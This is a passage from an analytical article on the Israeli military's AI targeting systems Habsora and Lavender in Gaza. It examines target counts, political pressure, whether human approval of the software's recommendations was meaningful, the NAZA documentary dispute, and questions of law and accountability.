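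Even if the rate is accurate, it is far too low to account for the bombing. At 17 to 20 targets a day, the software would have suggested about 580 to 700 targets in the first 35 days, less than 5 per cent of the 15,000 struck. Kochavi's wartime rate of 100 a day would give 3,500. Ynetnews reported in early November that the directorate was producing an average of 150 a day, which would give 5,250, or 35 per cent of the total, even if Israel struck every one.

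### Where the other targets came from

Some targets came from the list compiled before the war. Ynetnews reported that the directorate entered the war with several thousand targets in Gaza and then tripled its list. Habsora had been in use since at least 2021, so it may have suggested some of the prewar targets, which a count of wartime additions would miss.

Troops also found targets. By February 2024, according to Breaking Defense, 7,000 of the 29,000 air strikes in Gaza were "lightning strikes", which ground forces called in against an immediate threat or for another urgent reason. The data covered only air-launched weapons, not artillery. Breaking Defense also noted that the IDF does not define a "target". A tower hit by six bombs might count as one, and a building bombed in October and again in December might count as two. Other software also produced leads, including Lavender, which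 looks for people.

The IDF's *Operational Targets* (2024) reports about 32,000 targets struck from the air in Gaza by 2 April 2024. It also reports that the Intelligence Directorate's target centre had marked more than 3,600 new targets during the war. That is about 20 a day over 179 days, far below the 150 a day that Ynetnews reported.

The size of the earlier stock is uncertain, but according to an account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, the chief of staff said the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Even if it had 5,000 and struck all of them along with all 3,600 new ones, that would account for 8,600 strikes. The 7,000 called in by troops would bring the total to 15,600, leaving more than 16,000 of the 32,000 unexplained.

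Repeat strikes probably account for part of this gap. Units outside the target centre may also have approved many targets themselves, and Breaking Defense mentions strike cells at the Southern Command. If those units used Habsora, targets it generated also account for some of the gap. But the official figures don't support the idea that the target centre used software to produce most of the targets Israel bombed. The Washington Post's sources described a similar scale, saying that Habsora quickly generated "hundreds" of additional targets after the pre-war bank ran low.

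### Orders from above

The account of the cabinet meeting also supports another explanation for the pace, that Israel's leaders demanded it. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells the exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About 48 hours into the war, Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu said: "I don't care about targets. Bring down buildings."

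This account of a closed meeting is secondhand, but public statements from the same week are consistent with it. On 9 October Daniel Hagari, the IDF's chief spokesperson, said that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". One of Abraham's sources said that a senior intelligence officer had told subordinates to kill as many Hamas operatives as possible, and that the military relaxed its criteria for harming civilians accordingly. The source added that the military sometimes bombed based on a rough phone location to save the time needed to find a more precise one.

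By Halevi's figures, the air force struck 750 targets a day in the first two days of the war, well above the average of 537 for the first five days. Most of these targets came from a list that already existed, so new software could have made little difference that early. Leaders had decided to strike the listed targets quickly and to include large numbers of power targets.

Ben Daniel accepts that the intent came from the politicians, and argues that AI supplied "the means". On this view, the government wanted more destruction than the army's procedures could keep up with, and software turned intelligence into targets fast enough to meet that demand. It also made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. As evidence that the army no longer lacked targets, Ben Daniel cites the 15,000 struck by 10 November. That figure shows that the bombing continued, but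 the army could also have sustained it by hitting places twice, responding to troops' requests or accepting weaker grounds for a target.

The argument is stronger for the weeks after the pre-war list ran low. From 12 October to 10 November, Israel struck about 410 targets a day, enough to exhaust a list of 5,000 in 12 days, and ground troops did not arrive to call in strikes until the end of October. Two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that refilling the target bank with AI allowed the campaign to continue uninterrupted. Software therefore probably helped sustain the bombing, but the counts are not enough to support Ben Daniel's claim that the bombing could not have reached this scale without AI.

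Policy and software are hardest to separate in the attacks on junior militants at home. +972 reports an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Deciding that all of them were worth bombing at home would have made them potential targets without any new technology. But at the faster end of Mimran's range for manual work, 300 people would need more than 16 years to prepare 30,000 targets. The policy would have been largely impractical without some automated way of deciding who belonged to Hamas and where they lived.

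## The dispute over human approval, 2024 to 2026

The Israeli military and its main critics agree that a person approves every strike. Human Rights Watch (2024), which accuses the military of using faulty data, assessed four of the military's digital tools and concluded that none is an autonomous weapon, because a human separately decides whether to attack. The two sides disagree about whether that approval is a real check. It is one only if the person has time to examine a recommendation, can see the evidence behind it, and is free to reject it.

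Critics worry most about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people scrutinised the output of digital tools less, and sometimes relied on it even when other information contradicted it.

### The 20-second check was about Lavender

The best-known testimony about weak checking concerns a different system, Lavender. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported that it marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Habsora instead recommends buildings and other sites. Six intelligence officers told Abraham that the army relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was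 male. The officers knew that Lavender erred in about 10 per cent of cases.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. The software marked 37,000 people, but it is not known how many of them the army attacked.

Later writers sometimes mistakenly apply this testimony to both systems. Sylvia, for example, names the Gospel and Lavender together and then cites media reports of human checks lasting under a minute. Checking that a man belongs to Hamas is a different task from checking that a building has a military use, and the time spent on one does not show how much time is spent on the other. The systems are easy to conflate because both can lead to the same address, a suspected militant's home.

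### What witnesses said about checks on Habsora

The Washington Post published the closest available figure for how long analysts spent vetting Habsora's recommendations. It reported that analysts in the "target factory" had to vet recommendations from Habsora and Lavender, which took between three minutes and five hours. At those rates, an analyst could vet between one and 160 targets in an eight-hour shift. Three minutes may be enough to vet a rocket launcher seen in recent drone footage, but it is very little time to vet an apartment block. The newspaper did not give a typical time or separate figures for the two systems.

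The Washington Post also reported that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction but cut this to one at the start of the war, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any confirmation. Both reports concern Lavender.

The newspaper's evidence on Habsora is more about what happened after an analyst finished, when senior commanders received reports that did not separate algorithmic findings from human ones. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said, adding that even the person who wrote the report may not have known the difference. A commander who doesn't know a finding came from software has no particular reason to ask for a second source.

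Staffing changes may also have weakened the checks. Three people told the newspaper that Unit 8200 had cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. An analyst who reads little Arabic is less able to notice when software has misinterpreted an intercepted call.

Human Rights Watch found less information about Habsora than about Lavender. It thinks Habsora probably uses "positive unlabeled learning", in which a program learns from confirmed examples and many cases nobody has classified. That would fit JINSA's finding that the military had kept no records of rejected targets. But the evidence for this method comes from an officer's talk about a tool for finding people, so its use in Habsora is a guess.

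The organisation also says that the outputs of both systems are impossible to verify. This is probably too strong for Habsora, since The Washington Post's sources said analysts could open the information behind a prediction. An analyst could then catch a wrong address or a misread photograph, but would find it harder to notice that the program gives too much weight to a harmless feature, such as a covered yard.

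### The military's account in 2024

The IDF responded to the Lavender report in April 2024 with a statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). The IDF described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that information systems are "merely tools for analysts", who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. The statement did not mention Habsora. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observed that the IDF did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

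The IDF also said that it had no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. But in a February 2023 presentation cited by Human Rights Watch, Unit 8200's head of AI and data science described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The apparent contradiction does not involve Habsora, but it is a reason for caution about the military's descriptions of its own software.

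On 18 June 2024, the IDF published a longer account that covers Habsora by name, which it last revised on 19 October 2026. The current text requires an analyst's check and an officer's approval, and it prohibits using a Habsora suggestion as the only basis for a target. The IDF also says that its tools reduce errors and give analysts no intelligence they could not otherwise access.

The core of this account dates from 2024. Ten days after the original appeared, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt described the same sequence in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He wrote that analysts may reject suggestions, and that a team, which can include planners and legal advisers, later decides whether and how to attack. Schmitt had no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF used either system, and the military's operating procedure is not public.

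The IDF's description of what its rules require and the witnesses' descriptions of what people did could both be accurate if analysts under pressure followed the rules only nominally.

### The film NAZA and the replies to it

The documentary NAZA opened at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026. Its title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, which the military uses to mean the number of civilians it expects a strike to kill. Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor directed it, and The Guardian and James Wilson produced it. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers, mostly intelligence officers, at night on Tel Aviv rooftops over three years.

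One officer described hundreds of cases in which he cleared a strike knowing that a family was going about its normal life, with a television on or a baby crying. Asked why, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." The directors conclude that the mass killing of civilians was premeditated.

This officer described knowing who was in the house and approving the strike anyway. Automation bias does not explain that, and more time to check would have changed nothing. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had said in The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, "not because the machines are malfunctioning".

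The IDF rejected the allegations on 11 September. It said nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served in the military, and that junior soldiers could not know about some of what the witnesses discussed. It also said that only humans select and approve strikes. On 1 October it issued a more detailed rebuttal, which Ben Kimon (2026) reported point by point in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*.

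| Subject | The IDF's reply, in Ben Kimon | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI and target selection | AI has never independently selected targets | How closely analysts examined the software's suggestions |
| Strikes expected to kill 500 civilians | The IDF never planned, approved or carried out a strike with an expected toll anywhere near 500 | The highest expected toll that it did approve |
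| Fixed limits, such as 20 civilians for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander | Binding directives never gave automatic authorisation for such numbers | Whether commanders approved similar numbers case by case |
| The witnesses | They usually describe only the early, intelligence stages of a longer process | Whether the checks at those early stages were adequate |

According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the IDF argued that a witness might remember a preliminary estimate of the civilians near a target without knowing about precautions added later. This is a reasonable objection to some of the testimony. But Habsora is used in the early stages of targeting, when, by the IDF's own account, an analyst must test its suggestions. Intelligence officers are well placed to say whether analysts did so.

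The IDF also said the film cites no military directives or records, and gives no dates, locations or casualty figures for the strikes it describes. The filmmakers had declined to give the IDF a copy, so its reply relied on a representative who attended a screening, on press reports and on the directors' public statements.

The Guardian defended the testimony, saying that the NAZA team had spoken to more than 100 sources, according to Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film* (2026). When the film went online on 7 December, i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026) reported The Guardian's statement that it had checked the testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations into individual strikes and the accounts of other confidential sources. The newspaper also said that some witnesses had taken part in several stages of the process,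 including final approval.

If so, the IDF's objection fails for those witnesses. But The Guardian helped produce the film, so it is not a neutral judge of it. Abraham and Szor had also already published some of the 24 testimonies in earlier investigations for +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, so not all of them are new evidence.

### What the law asks of the person approving

Schmitt sets out three rules of the law of armed conflict that apply to targeting. Under distinction, forces may attack only military objectives, fighters and people taking a direct part in hostilities. They must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, including verifying the target. Under proportionality, the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

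All three depend on the facts of a particular attack. A workshop that made rockets in May might be making furniture by October. Even if it still makes rockets, whether destroying it justifies ten expected deaths depends on how many rockets it makes and who else is in the building. Software can help establish the facts, but someone has to judge what is excessive, as the IDF accepts.

Human Rights Watch adds that international law does not recognise "power targets" as a category. Each tower or public building must qualify as a military objective in its own right, whatever effect its destruction might have on morale.

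### How volume and deference weaken a check

Critics of the military's process argue that analysts receive too many recommendations, and trust them too much, to exercise much judgment. Suppose a program flags 189 buildings, of which 90 have a military use and 99 do not. If analysts approve all 90 and reject nine in ten of the others, about 10 of the 100 approved targets are wrong. If they are rushed and reject only three in ten, about 69 of 159 are wrong. The share of mistakes rises from 10 to 43 per cent with the same software.

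The usual reply is that an analyst's check is only one of several. Schmitt makes this argument about the 20 seconds spent on Lavender's output, and it applies at least as well to Habsora, since an officer, legal advisers and a commander may all review a target after the analyst. The protection they add depends on whether they examine the evidence afresh. For example, if 80 wrong targets reach three reviewers and each independently catches half of those that remain, 10 get through, compared with 40 if the second and third reviewers simply trust the first.

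Later reviewers may also assess a strike without checking whether the target was identified correctly. A lawyer who reads that a building stores rockets can assess whether the expected harm is proportionate, but may have no way of knowing that the building is a bakery.

Schmitt also argues that people in combat often trust their own instincts more than a machine, and that commanders in particular dislike giving up control. However, an intelligence officer told The Washington Post that he had seen the military use AI to cut corners in targeting decisions. Schmitt himself calls reports of analysts accepting whatever the systems produce "especially troubling".

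### Can the software make strikes more precise?

The best argument for Habsora is that it can help the military obey the law. Analysts with too much information to read may miss the one report that shows a building is empty or in civilian use. Software that finds the report could prevent a mistake. Schmitt adds that if planners know which part of a building an armed group uses, they may be able to choose a weapon that spares the rest. He considers it arguable that failing to use such tools would sometimes breach the duty to take precautions.

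The IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced civilian harm. The IDF has published no error rates that would let anyone test this claim. Tal Mimran, the former IDF legal adviser, called AI a "game-changer" for pace but did not think it had done the same for quality. RUSI also judged that the evidence pointed more to gains in speed than in accuracy.

The military can use the time saved by software either to check each target more carefully or to approve more. In the first weeks of the war, the pressure was to approve more targets.

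According to Schmitt, Habsora does not estimate civilian harm. Other software does, and its data may be poor. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the military's evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included information about people's movements and population figures that matched ten-year-old census data. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data. If planners relied on the old figures after most of Gaza's people had fled their homes, some of their estimates would have been badly wrong.

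Even a perfect estimate of civilian deaths protects civilians only if a high estimate can stop a strike. Mimran told The Washington Post that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for one high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation, cited soldiers' testimony that the ratio in the current war was about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member. The IDF denies that its directives ever authorised fixed numbers automatically. If the testimony is right, the higher limit would have led to many civilian deaths even if the software had made no errors.

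### Hamas's presence among civilians

The IDF also attributes much of the harm to Hamas operating among civilians. This can make civilian deaths likely even in a lawful, carefully planned strike, so a high death toll alone cannot show that analysts failed to check Habsora's suggestions.

The argument is stronger for strikes on places in military use, such as a command post under an apartment block, than for attacks on junior militants in homes that had no other military use. The law allows attacks on fighters at home, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges, but the attacker must still take precautions and weigh the harm to the family and neighbours.

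Hamas's methods also make careful checking more important. When fighters hide among civilians, military and civilian buildings look more alike, and software that searches for patterns is more likely to mistake one for the other.

### Who is responsible for a mistake?

Some critics fear that nobody will be held accountable when software contributes to an unlawful strike. The developer could say that he did not choose the building, the analyst that he was working from a recommendation under a deadline, and the commander that he relied on a file others had approved. Human Rights Watch warns that such systems also lack the documentation needed to work out who was responsible.

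The law on state responsibility is fairly clear. Schmitt notes that Israel is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their authority. The IDF says that human commanders make the decisions, and Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch likewise said in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* that how the systems are used comes down to "human decisions".

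Individual responsibility is harder to establish because it depends on what each person knew. A commander who approved a strike on a wrongly identified building may have known only what was in the file, whereas an officer who cleared a strike after hearing a family through a phone knew much more.

Human Rights Watch (2024) sent the military detailed questions on 13 May 2024 and had received no answer by September. It called for impartial investigations. The IDF says its own assessments after strikes have led it to review hundreds of incidents. Investigators tracing a wrong target would need to know whether the mistake began with Habsora, an informant or an analyst, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not record this.
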